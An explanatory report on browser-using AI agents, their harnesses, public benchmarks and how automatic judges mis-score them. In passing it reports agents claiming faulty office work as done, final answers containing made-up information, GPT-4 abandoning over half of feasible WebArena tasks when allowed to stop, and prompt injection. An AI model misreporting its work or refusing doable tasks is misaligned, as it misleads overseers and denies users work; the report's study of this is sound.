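# Browser-agent benchmarks and competitions, and where language-model agents still fail at open-ended tasks

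## What is a browser agent, and how does it work?

A browser agent is a language model that operates websites. A user asks it in ordinary words to do something, such as reserve a restaurant table or copy figures out of an online dashboard, and it reads pages, clicks, types and moves between pages until it judges the job finished. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) lists several recent consumer products: Anthropic's first tools for controlling a computer in October 2024, the Comet browser from the search company Perplexity in July 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a later version in which a browser opens in a side panel of the company's desktop app and the model fills in forms while the user does something else.

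### The loop

A language model takes in text, and in current versions images, and outputs text. It cannot open a page or press a button itself, so every browser agent also has a harness, the software that shows the model the page and carries out its actions in the browser. The model and the harness communicate through tool use. A developer gives the model a list of named operations and the inputs each one takes, the model writes a request for one of them, and the harness runs it and sends back the result.

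Google's developer guide describes the resulting loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain point, and a short reason for it. The harness performs the action in the browser and sends back a new screenshot, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of an action, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

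In an example from Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the user asks how to get started with a piece of software documentation. The model requests two operations, one to open the address and one to read the page. It receives a list of five elements, including a link labeled "Getting started" and tagged ref_2, and can then request a click on ref_2. The model can also request several actions at once, such as clicking the search box, typing a word, and pressing Enter. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because the model planned the later actions assuming the earlier ones had worked.

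The model retains nothing between rounds except what the harness sends it again, and developers have to limit how much it sends. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), an early system that booked restaurant tables, kept only the past actions and the current page, since the code of a single page can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) sends the full text of the model's earlier thoughts and actions but only the five latest screenshots. An agent thirty steps into a task may therefore have a note that it set a date, but not the page on which it did so. Han also divides the harness's work in each round into parsing the model's reply, executing the action, reporting the effect and showing what the model needs next. A fault in any of these steps can look like bad reasoning by the model.

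### Two ways of seeing a page

The harness can send the model a screenshot, and the model then returns pixel coordinates. Google's model instead returns positions on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, whatever the screen size, and the harness converts them to pixels. In a window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, a click at grid position (450, 120) lands 450/1,000 × 1,440 = 648 pixels across and 120/1,000 × 900 = 108 pixels down.

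The alternative is the page structure, or DOM, which is the browser's text description of a page's elements. The full version can be very long. Vardanyan, who runs a company that sells a browser agent, shows a single text box labeled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes up more than 100 lines of page code. Browsers also keep a condensed version, the accessibility tree, for the screen readers that blind people use. It drops the decoration and keeps each element's role and label, so the same box needs only two short entries. The harness tags each entry with a reference, and the model gives that reference instead of a position. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows one wiki page in both formats. The page code nests a link tag inside a heading tag, while the accessibility tree lists the heading and the link on two short lines, each with a number, a role and the name "HomePage".

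Each view leaves things out. A screenshot covers only the visible part of the page, so an agent that relies on it has to scroll to find a button further down, while an agent with the page structure may already have that button in its list, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out. Han found that some dropdown menus never appear in the screenshot because the browser draws them outside the page; in one task the model clicked the same menu nine times and gave up. Some charts show a value only while the pointer rests on them. Small targets used to cause problems too. When Vardanyan tried Atlas in October 2025, it sometimes needed several minutes to pick a day from a calendar whose cells were 24 pixels wide. But Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that several leading models lost nothing to misplaced clicks or keystrokes in its office tasks.

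Reading the page structure fails in other cases. Google Sheets and the design program Figma draw much of their interface on a canvas, a drawing surface whose contents the browser can't list as separate elements. Many ordinary sites have buttons without labels. If a dialog box covers other buttons and the text doesn't record which is on top, the agent may try to click something underneath. Han also found sites that disguise numbers by storing them as odd characters that only the site's own font displays as digits, so the numbers are readable in a screenshot but not in the page text.

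There is no consensus on whether agents should work from screenshots or the accessibility tree. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test that spans phones, desktops and the web, uses screenshots alone for its main results because every device can supply them. Anthropic advises developers to prefer element references where the accessibility tree is usable, because a reference still works after the layout shifts and the text often takes fewer tokens than an image. It recommends coordinates elsewhere, and its browser tool offers both and lets the model switch. Some harnesses draw numbered labels on the screenshot so that the model can answer "click 5". Vardanyan found these labels workable with a handful of elements but unreadable on a crowded calendar.

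### What the agent can do

The lists of actions vary in length but provide much the same functions. Putta and colleagues gave their agent seven actions, Artificial Analysis gives its agents 17, and Anthropic's browser tool has 31, four of which are off unless the developer enables them.

| Purpose | Usual actions |
|---|---|
| Look | take a screenshot, zoom in, read the page structure, search the page for a word |
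| Point | click, double-click, hover, drag |
| Enter | type text, press a key, choose from a menu, upload a file |
| Move | open an address, go back, scroll, wait, switch tabs |
| Stop | give a final answer, ask the user for help |

In a newer approach, the model writes a short program that drives the browser instead of choosing actions from a menu. One request can then include a dozen clicks, a loop and a condition. OpenAI recommends this method for its GPT-6 Astra model and keeps structured mouse and keyboard actions as an alternative.

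### One task, step by step

Putta and colleagues used requests like one to reserve a table for four at the restaurant Cecconi's, on the booking site OpenTable, at 7 p.m. on a given date. *Work2Skill* (2026), which turns recordings of people at work into written instructions for agents, contains a detailed procedure for a similar booking on a mock site. The following example run combines the two.

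1. The agent *perceives* the opening page and *decides* how to reach the restaurant. It *acts* by typing the name into the search box, then *checks* that the result is the right restaurant in the right city, since the site may have started from another location.
2. On the restaurant's page it has to *perceive* a booking panel with a date, a time and a party size, each of which probably already holds a default value.
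3. It *acts* on the calendar to set the date, then looks at the page again to *check* that the field has changed.
4. It sets the party size to four and the time to seven, and *checks* both. Fields can fall back to their defaults when the page reloads.
5. It *acts* by asking for available tables, and *perceives* the answer. Nothing before this point could have told the agent whether seven o'clock was free. If it is not, the agent must *decide* what to do, and the two works differ: Putta and colleagues allow that the model may have to take the closest slot, whereas the *Work2Skill* procedure forbids any other time unless the request permits it.
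6. The site may offer a choice between indoor and outdoor seating. If the request is silent, Putta and colleagues want the agent to *decide* to ask the user.
7. The agent enters the name and contact details and *checks* restaurant, date, time and party size against the request before it *acts* on the last button. OpenAI's booking demonstration stops here and waits for a person to approve.
8. It opens the list of reservations and *checks* that the booking is there with the right details. Only then should it report success.

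Several of these take more than one action, and Putta and colleagues put the average at 13.9 steps per booking. None of them is hard, but an early error can carry through the rest of the booking. If the party size is still two after step 4, every later page will look normal, and the agent will catch the error only by deliberately comparing the page with the request. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* warns developers that the model sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step succeeded.

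### How this differs from a programming interface

Many online services also have a programming interface, or API, which is a published list of the requests that other software may send, with the exact form of each request and reply. If a booking site offered one, an agent could send the restaurant, date, time and party size in one message and get back either a confirmation or a defined error. That would also be tool use, but a request to book a table can only do that, while a click at a given point may open a menu or confirm a payment, depending on what the page shows at that moment. The agent has to work out from the next page what the click did. The site's owner can also move the button without notice.

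Using a browser is clumsier than using code tools. *WebChallenger* (2026), which describes a harness for small models, contrasts people, who skim, remember where things are, and run through "click, type, pick a suggestion" as one habit, with a model in a simple harness, which re-reads the entire page after each small action. Asking the model for several actions at once reduces this re-reading but doesn't eliminate it. When Artificial Analysis gave the leading models the same office tasks with code tools and no browser, an attempt cost between a third and a half as much as with a browser. Browsing also exposes the model to text written by strangers, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, where an agent mistakes text on a page for an instruction.

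The advantage of using a browser is that an agent can at least attempt useful work that has no public API. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) lists dashboards, administration panels and form-heavy procedures as examples.

### Open-ended tasks

A task is open-ended when nobody has specified its steps in advance, and often nobody has specified what counts as success either. Some tasks are more open-ended than others. *WebPageBench* (2026) includes the task of adding any item from a catalogue to the shopping cart, which takes few steps and has a clear result. The Cecconi's booking leaves the steps to the agent, but anyone can check afterwards whether the table was booked. Planning an evening out that visiting clients will enjoy is more open-ended still. Two competent assistants would plan it differently, and their employer might not know which plan was better until the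 evening was over.

A task can be long without being open-ended, since a task of several hundred steps can have an exact answer. It can also be underspecified without being open-ended, when the user wants something definite but leaves it out of the request. For example, an agent in *iPrefBench* (2026) is told only that a trip is "a few days coming up" and books whatever dates the app shows by default.

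### Benchmarks, success rates and judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an agent has succeeded at each one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) follows the usual structure. Its tasks come from templates, each with an instruction containing blanks, values to fill them (such as a city, a type of lodging or a swimming pool), and the conditions that a successful run must meet.

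The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes under that rule. A task with several parts counts only if the agent completes all of them. In one *Work2Skill* task, the agent must book a table for ten, look up three other restaurants, and save the best two. Two of the agents booked the right table with the right note but neglected the rest, so their runs count as failures, the same as a run that never found the site. Some benchmarks therefore give partial credit for each item and report an average score, which is not directly comparable to a success rate.

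With hundreds of tasks and many agents, researchers rarely inspect every run themselves. They use an automatic judge, either an ordinary program or another language model. *WebPageBench* uses a program that reads the events a site records. To pass a train ticket task, the agent must choose both cities, the date, the train and the fare, then add the ticket to the cart, then pay successfully. Artificial Analysis runs a program over the saved office files. These programs give the same verdict every time they check the same run, but they need access to the site's records or the finished file, and researchers usually have neither on a public website.

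Putta and colleagues faced that problem on OpenTable and used a language model, GPT-4V, to check each run. Given a shortened history of the run and the final screenshot, it had to confirm four things: the date and time, the party size, the user's details, and a click on the button that completes the reservation. It did not check the restaurant's own records. *Fara-1.5* (2026) uses two language models together to give separate verdicts on the agent's process and its outcome. One of its sample runs passes on process but fails on outcome.

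## What do browser-agent benchmarks measure, and which have agents nearly solved?

Browser-agent benchmarks mostly measure how often an agent reaches a checkable result. They differ in where the agent works and how researchers check the result. WebArena runs on copies of websites, while WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web use live ones. BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. A test that Artificial Analysis published in December 2026 covers office work in the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Agents have nearly solved all of these except perhaps WebArena, where published scores are lower but older.

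Most of the recent scores in the table come from Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* as of mid-November 2026. Steel.dev, which sells cloud browsers to agent developers, collects the scores from papers, launch posts and code repositories. Many of the scores are developers' figures for their own products.

| Test | Size | Early score | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 tasks on copied sites | 14.4%, GPT-4 (2023) | 74.3%, WebTactix |
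| WebVoyager | 643 tasks on 15 live sites | 59.1%, GPT-4V (2024) | 99.2%, browser-control with Fable 5 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 live sites | 61.3%, OpenAI's Operator (2025) | 97.0%, Browser Use Cloud |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 questions | 0.6%, GPT-4o (2025) | 92.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
| Artificial Analysis office tasks | 52 tasks | 98% at publication (2026) | 98%, three models |

The office score is an average that includes partial credit, while the others are success rates. Each score measures a whole system, including the harness and the number of attempts the developer allowed, so a gap of a point or two between systems may have nothing to do with the models.

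### Copies of websites

Public websites are hard to run experiments on because their contents change from week to week, they may block programs with CAPTCHAs (puzzles for telling people from bots), and any order an agent places is real. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) avoided these problems in *WebArena* by building their own sites from open-source software: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a panel for managing an online store. They filled these with data sampled from real sites, added a map and a copy of the English Wikipedia, and wrote scripts that reset everything to the same starting state. They chose which kinds of site to build by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories.

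The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and two tasks from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, "Fork metaseq" requires making a personal copy of one code project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires finding and copying every project that the company hosts on the site.

In one sample task, the agent has to post a question on the forum asking whether a person needs a car in New York. A program finds the newest post and checks that it is in the New York forum and contains "a car in NYC". The agent can take any route, since the program checks only the site's final contents. Other tasks require an answer in words. When asked which customer has canceled the most orders, the agent must reply with exactly "Samantha Jones". For looser answers, such as a comparison of walking and driving times, GPT-4 judges whether the reply means the same as the reference answer.

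Zhou and colleagues also included some impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish. The agent passes if it says the task can't be done. When the instructions told GPT-4 to stop at impossible tasks, it also gave up on 54.9% of the possible ones. Without that instruction, its overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, although it recognized fewer of the impossible tasks.

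For comparison, five computer science graduate students tried 170 of the tasks and completed 78.24%, taking 110 seconds on average. Half of their failures were mistakes such as giving a distance when the task asked for a time, or filling in only part of a form. A careful agent could therefore score higher than the students, and one that only matched them would still fail more than a fifth of the tasks.

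Steel.dev's *WebArena* page, last updated in May 2026, ranks a system called WebTactix first, at 74.3%. WebTactix's developers report 594 correct tasks out of 812, which is 73.2%. The listed figure would match 594 out of 799. Both figures are within about five points of the students' score. OpenAI's Operator, an agent from early 2025, scores 58.1%.

These scores probably understate what agents can do now. WebTactix runs on DeepSeek v3.2, and the May list contains no run with Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The same three systems still led in November, most likely because the leading laboratories have stopped reporting results on this benchmark. If so, the 74% score is weak evidence about whether their current agents would saturate it.

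### Live websites

One WebVoyager task is to find the Apple store closest to zip code 90038 where a customer can pick up a Smart Folio case for an iPad. The agent has to find the case on Apple's site, enter the zip code and read off the store, which in one successful run was the Apple Tower Theatre in Los Angeles. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) compiled 643 such tasks for *WebVoyager*. The tasks cover 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Booking, Google Flights, GitHub and ESPN, but no sites that need a login or show CAPTCHAs. The team adapted the first few tasks from an older collection, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more, and checked by hand that the answers could be found on the sites.

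Checking an answer is harder on a live site because information such as stock and flight prices changes. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a fixed reference answer. For the rest, He and colleagues recorded one or more acceptable answers and had people judge from each run's screenshots and actions whether the agent had succeeded. They also tried GPT-4V as an automatic judge, which agreed with the people 85.3% of the time.

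The first agent, GPT-4V in a harness with numbered labels on the screenshots, completed 59.1% of the tasks. It had at most 15 steps, and 44.4% of its failures came from getting stuck until the steps ran out. GPT-4o, in the same harness, scored only 28.6% on Google Flights, where it often made the simple error of not selecting "one way" when searching for a one-way flight.

Agents now have little trouble with tasks like these. OpenAI reported 87% for Operator in early 2025, and Steel.dev's *WebVoyager* page lists a self-reported 98.5% for a system called Alumnium by March 2026. The current leader in Steel.dev's overall list, browser-control with Fable 5, is at 99.19%. That percentage doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 643, so its developer may have dropped some outdated tasks, as others have done, or averaged several runs. Either way, the benchmark stopped distinguishing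 good agents from very good ones some time ago.

WebVoyager was also easier than it looked. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a deliberately simple agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there without clicking on anything else. It succeeded at 51 of 100 randomly chosen WebVoyager tasks, so about half of the benchmark can be done with little or no use of the website named in the task. An agent that scores 99% can reliably find things on well-known sites, but its score isn't good evidence that it can use sites with unfamiliar controls.

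Xue and colleagues wrote Online-Mind2Web as a harder replacement. They started from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that ordinary people had written for real sites, and found that 47% of a sample of 650 no longer worked or had outdated reference routes. They kept 167 of the tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and added 75 new ones, for a total of 300. The tasks cover 136 sites, compared with WebVoyager's 15. They count a task as easy if a person needs at most five steps, medium at six to ten, and hard at eleven or more.

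In a sample task on Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page, the agent has to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. It has to find the site's filters for job type, county and pay and set each correctly, because a search for "legal jobs San Diego" isn't enough. In their tests, Xue and colleagues started each agent on the right site and told it not to use Google. Their simple search agent completed 22% of a sample of the benchmark's tasks, and 3% of the hard ones.

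At least two people judged every run in the original study, and a third settled disagreements. Xue and colleagues also provided an automatic judge, WebJudge, for later users. It uses a language model to list the task's requirements, select the relevant screenshots, and decide whether the agent succeeded. Its verdicts matched human judgments about 85% of the time.

Human judges found that Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents each completed about 30%, including some whose developers had reported far better results on WebVoyager. Claude completed 90.4% of the easy tasks but only 32.4% of the hard ones. Of Operator's errors, 57.7% involved filters and sorting, such as leaving out a price limit or setting the wrong range.

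Princeton researchers also ran independent tests of 2025 models during that period for their leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*. The highest score was 42.33%, from GPT-5 in a harness called SeeAct. The same model scored 32.00% in another harness. The researchers have since paused the leaderboard, so it includes no 2026 models.

The 97% figure is from Browser Use, the company whose open-source harness Artificial Analysis adapted for its office tasks. Browser Use reports that it ran all 300 tasks on the live sites and removed none. It scored the results with its own judge, which is also an agent. OpenAI reported 93.0% for GPT-5.4 using a different judge that looks at screenshots, and according to Steel.dev the data from that run isn't public. These results therefore don't establish that Browser Use's agent is four points better than OpenAI's.

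But two other developers have reported about 90% and published their results for every task. With four separate teams at 90% or more by April 2026, the benchmark is probably no longer difficult for the best agents, even if some of the judges were too lenient. However, the highest score that Steel.dev's list explicitly credits to human judges is 78.7%, for an older system called Navigator. The list does not show that people have checked the newer agents in the same way.

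### Facts that are hard to find

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but take a lot of browsing to find. A question might ask for the title of a research paper, given only the conference, a range of years and the colleges that two of its authors attended. Checking a proposed title takes a few minutes, but finding it may mean looking up author biographies for hundreds of papers, because no search engine indexes papers by that combination of facts.

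A BrowseComp score is the share of final answers that are correct, with no credit for a sensible search that leads to a wrong answer. When OpenAI released the test in 2025, GPT-4o got 0.6%. It had no browser in that run, so part of the rise since then comes from letting models look things up instead of guessing from memory. Steel.dev now lists 92.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 91.2% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Because the top three scores are within a point of each other, BrowseComp is no longer very useful for ranking the leading models.

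BrowseComp tests whether an agent can search persistently, read a great deal and keep track of which candidates it has ruled out. These skills are valuable for research, but unlike the job search in San Diego, BrowseComp doesn't require the agent to set filters or fill in forms. Doing well on it therefore doesn't show that the agent could book the restaurant table from the earlier example.

### Office work in a browser

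Artificial Analysis set out to build a benchmark that would separate the leading models, but found that they had already saturated it and published the results as a study instead. In each of the 52 main tasks, the agent gets a short brief and edits one or more Office files in a real OneDrive folder, using Excel, Word or PowerPoint for the web.

The agent works from screenshots alone, without the document's text, an accessibility tree or direct access to the files. The page structure wouldn't help much anyway, because Office for the web, like Google Sheets, relies on a canvas. Most tasks allow 120 rounds of the loop, or 170 if the agent has to deliver a second file, and every main task has a two-hour limit.

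For example, a spreadsheet might list paper, ink and tape for May and June but lack the June total. The agent must enter it in cell C5 and save the file. It clicks the cell, types 200 and presses Enter. A program then opens the saved file and checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed. No language model grades the work, so a persuasive final message can't raise the score. The program checks each file item by item and gives partial credit.

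GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder by revising them until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and adding more of whatever had caused errors in earlier runs. None of these methods produced tasks that were both fair and able to separate the top models on browser use.

The leading models lost most of their points on two tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, in which the agent has to follow a drawn line. These tasks account for all of the points Opus lost, more than 90% of those Astra lost, and more than 80% of those Terra and Sol lost. Opus's 2% loss over 52 tasks is about one task's worth of credit, so it must have earned about half the credit on these two. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the other three scored between 99.5% and 99.9%, so the order of the top four depends on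 how well each model traces a line.

The leading models rarely misclick. Artificial Analysis audited the points that seven models lost and found that misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the losses, depending on the model. Most of these errors resemble copying a figure from the wrong line.

Running the task again often doesn't help. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt. Running the same agent twice and comparing the files would miss many of these errors, since both copies would contain them. The agents also usually reported the faulty work as done, so their reports are not much of a safeguard.

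Speed still varies widely. Artificial Analysis estimates 1.5 minutes per task for Astra and Sol, 7.8 minutes for Opus and about an hour for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It calculates these times from how much text each model produces and how fast, so they exclude time spent waiting for pages to load.

The study's title calls browser-based office work "solved". That seems fair for work like these 52 tasks, where the brief is clear, the agent has the files it needs, and a program can check whether the result is right. Plenty of office work is like this, but a good deal of it also involves deciding what the spreadsheet should contain, which the 98% score doesn't measure.

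### What the scores leave out

Agents in these tests rarely change anything on a real website that matters to someone else. One WebVoyager task is to put a blue iPhone 12 Pro in a shopping cart, but none of the benchmark's sites needs a login, so the agent never manages anyone's account. BrowseComp involves only reading. WebArena has agents post messages, delete reviews and buy things, but on copies of sites that a script can reset. The office agents edit real files, but in a folder that exists for the test. ClawBench is a partial exception because it includes purchases, appointments and job applications on 144 live platforms. Its best score in Steel.dev's list is only 33.3%, from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

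The benchmarks' goals are also clearer than many real requests. Xue and colleagues removed or rewrote Online-Mind2Web tasks that had more than one reasonable interpretation. That was sensible, because judges who understand a task differently can't give consistent verdicts, but it means that a high score is almost no evidence of how well an agent handles a vague request. WebVoyager does keep some loosely defined tasks, such as writing a summary, and accepts a range of answers to them. WebArena, WebVoyager and the office test don't include asking the user a question among the agent's possible actions, so an agent that is unsure what the user meant has to guess or give up.

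Finally, most of the tasks are short. A person needs under two minutes for a typical WebArena task, the first WebVoyager agent was limited to 15 steps, and an Online-Mind2Web task counts as "hard" at eleven steps. Artificial Analysis built 25 longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files each and between 350 and 900 rounds. The clearest sign so far that length matters comes from OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop jobs that include work on websites. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model that scored 98% on the office tasks scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

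## How far can the scores be trusted?

Producing a success rate takes four steps: researchers write the tasks, the harness records what the agent does, a judge decides whether each run succeeded, and someone combines the verdicts into one number. An error at any step can make the score too low or too high. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) groups benchmark errors by roughly these steps.

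| Link | Score too low | Score too high |
|---|---|---|
| Task | the site has changed or blocks the agent | the model already knows the answer |
| Recording | the screenshot that proves success is missing | the screenshot that shows the mistake is missing |
| Judge | rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form | believes the agent's closing message |
| Summary | a nearly complete run counts as zero | only the best of several attempts counts |

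The high scores of 2026 are good evidence that agents have improved a great deal since 2025, but much weaker evidence that one agent is better than another, because changing only the judge can move a score by ten points or more.

### Good runs marked as failures

For their audit, published in July 2026, Dong and colleagues took 150 public recordings of runs (trajectories) that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Four were web benchmarks, which supplied 93 of the runs: WebArena, its image-based relative VisualWebArena, AssistantBench (questions to answer on the open web) and WorkArena (tasks in the business software ServiceNow). The other 57 came from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed.

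A review of 150 failures concluded that 23 (15.3%) had been wrongly recorded as failures. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the judge failed it. For example, a WebArena agent correctly picked out the five posts that recommended a single book, but the answer-matching program rejected its list. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another, and an OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

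The 15.3% is a rough figure. Sampling error alone puts it anywhere between 10% and 22%, and the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs they all saw, the share of verdicts they judged wrong ranged from 7.7% (Claude) to 20.2% (one of the human groups). The rate also varied by benchmark. The reviewers attributed five of WebArena's 23 failures to judge errors, but none of WorkArena's 24.

A second audit supports the figure for judge errors. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena in four settings and had people review every failure. In the best setting, the benchmark's program accepted 51 runs (30.9%), and the reviewers accepted 12 more, raising the success rate to 38.2%. Across all four settings, the reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures (about 10%).

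Errors like these can also distort comparisons. Gan and colleagues compared two settings that differed only in the number of actions the agent was allowed. The program counted 49 completed tasks with 15 actions and 43 with 25, suggesting that allowing more actions made the agent worse. After review, the counts were 58 and 57.

The effect of wrongly marked failures depends on the agent's score. If a tenth of an agent's failures were actually correct answers, a score of 60% should be 64%, while a score of 98% should be 98.2%. But the share is probably higher for very strong agents. If a judge rejects correct answers on 3% of tasks regardless of the agent, a perfect agent would score 97%, and all of its recorded failures would be the judge's mistakes.

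### Why failures alone can't settle it

Both audits covered only runs marked as failures, so they could only raise scores. Suppose a judge passes 600 of 1,000 runs, and an audit finds that 40 of the 400 failures were really successes. The true score is 64% if all 600 passes were correct, but 54% if 100 of them were wrong. The audit can't distinguish between these cases because it didn't cover the passes.

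*CUA-Universe* (2026) tests agents that use both graphical programs and typed commands. To check its automatic judge, three people rescored 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, without seeing its scores. Of the accepted runs, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes. Of the rejected runs, 25 (5.2%) were full successes. So an automatic judge can be very reliable, at least in the 16 applications of that test, but the record of such judges on live websites is more mixed.

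### Failed runs marked as successes

Lenient judging on WebVoyager may help explain why agents scored so much higher there than on Online-Mind2Web, although Online-Mind2Web's tasks were also harder. Browser Use reported close to 90% on WebVoyager using that benchmark's own judge. On Online-Mind2Web, where people judged the runs, it did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al.) found that the WebVoyager judge often passed failed runs, mainly because it relies on the agent's final answer, which sometimes contained made-up information.

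WebJudge, an automated judge, ignores the agent's final answer, but its results still depended heavily on the model doing the judging. For the same Operator runs that people scored at 61.3%, WebJudge gave 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with OpenAI's o4-mini. With o4-mini, it disagreed with people on about 16% of the runs, even though the overall scores were close. The published percentages imply that it passed about 20 failed runs and failed about 29 successful ones, so most of the errors canceled out.

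*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports more serious leniency. The team had outside reviewers label 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. The WebVoyager judge passed 60% of the runs that people had marked as failures, and WebJudge passed 40%. When both judges used the newer GPT-5.2, these rates fell to 28% and 26%. The team's own judge, which checks each requirement against the screenshots most relevant to it, passed only 8% of the failures, but it also rejected 31% of the runs that people had accepted.

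The team then used this stricter judge to rescore runs by GPT-5. The score fell from 90.6% to 71.0% on WebVoyager and from 62.0% to 48.6% on Online-Mind2Web. The true figures probably lie in between, since the strict judge is known to reject good runs. It is hard to say where, because an error rate measured on one agent and one set of tasks doesn't necessarily apply to another. If the judge had also rejected 31% of the good runs on WebVoyager, for example, even a perfect agent would have scored only 69%, so the judge's error rate must have been lower there.

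Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues forgive an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6 but fail one that buys an unrequested warranty along with the product. They rejected eight of 30 runs that another team's annotators had accepted. People also overlook things. Outside reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts after seeing the strict judge's reasoning, nearly all from success to failure, though some may have just deferred to the judge.

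A model judge can score agents on live sites about as strictly as people do. In *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026), three people rechecked samples of WebVoyager runs from two versions of an agent. The model judge had scored the versions at 51.8% and 36.3%, and the human estimates were 52.5% and 36.9%.

### What has changed since 2025

*An Illusion of Progress?* is out of date as a description of current agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a score of 92.8% for GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 61.3% for Operator.

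Lenient judging can't explain most of that rise. Suppose OpenAI's judge was as bad as the worst one in the Microsoft tests, and passed 60% of failed runs and every successful one. If the agent completed a share *T* of the tasks, its reported score would be *T* + 0.6(1 − *T*). For that to equal 92.8%, *T* has to be 82%, or higher if the judge also failed some successful runs. So unless the judge was worse than any in those tests, the agent completed more than four-fifths of the tasks.

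But such errors are large enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard, and they don't all go in the same direction. For Navigator, an agent from the company Yutori, Steel.dev lists 78.7% from human judges and 64.7% from WebJudge. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Yutori reports 69.0% from human judges and 57.3% from WebJudge. WebJudge scored both agents much too low, although it ranked them in the same order as people did.

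OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, now ranks human and automatic evaluation results separately on its *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*. According to Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, developers must submit both to be listed, and WebJudge is still off by 6 to 10%. Careerflow carries out the human evaluations, so it has an interest in reporting WebJudge's errors, but the figure is consistent with the other evidence.

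### Gaps in the recording

A judge can only assess what the harness saved. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their 150 recordings and left the text, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict on 12 runs and Claude on 13. GPT-5.5 detected 8 judge errors instead of 14, and Claude detected 6 instead of 10. A developer who publishes only a log of actions therefore makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, including those that lowered the developer's own score.

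Too many screenshots can also make a judge less reliable. Operator often took more than 100 per run, and Xue and colleagues found that the WebVoyager judge, which takes every screenshot as input, agreed with people less as runs grew longer. Another older judge used only the last screenshot, so it missed what had happened earlier. WebJudge selects the relevant screenshots, and its agreement with people stayed reasonably high up to about 80 steps.

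Some mistakes show up only in the full log. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2026) used a language model to search the logs of four of the nine benchmarks they ran, and found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. A judge that checked only whether a booking existed would miss this error.

### Tasks that go out of date

Tasks on live websites go out of date quickly. Xue and colleagues found that nearly half of their sample from the older Mind2Web collection was unusable. In the 150-run audit, five of the 23 AssistantBench failures came from tasks broken by dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. Outdated reference answers are harder to spot, since an agent may report today's correct price and be marked wrong because the reference answer is last year's price.

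Researchers usually drop or replace such tasks, so two scores on the same benchmark may cover different tasks. Xue and colleagues promised to replace outdated Online-Mind2Web tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. Rosset and colleagues' results for GPT-5 cover 593 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks and 276 of Online-Mind2Web's 300. GPT-5 scored 62.0% on those 276 tasks, or about 171 successes, according to Online-Mind2Web's own judge. Its score on all 300 would be 57% if it failed every missing task and 65% if it completed them all.

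A task is hard to score when the site blocks the agent, because the user gets nothing but the agent may have done everything right. Rosset and colleagues score process and outcome separately, so an agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall gets full credit for process and fails on outcome. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 scored 64.9% for process and 48.6% for outcome with their judge. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent needs the outcome score, though a developer might prefer the process score when deciding what to fix.

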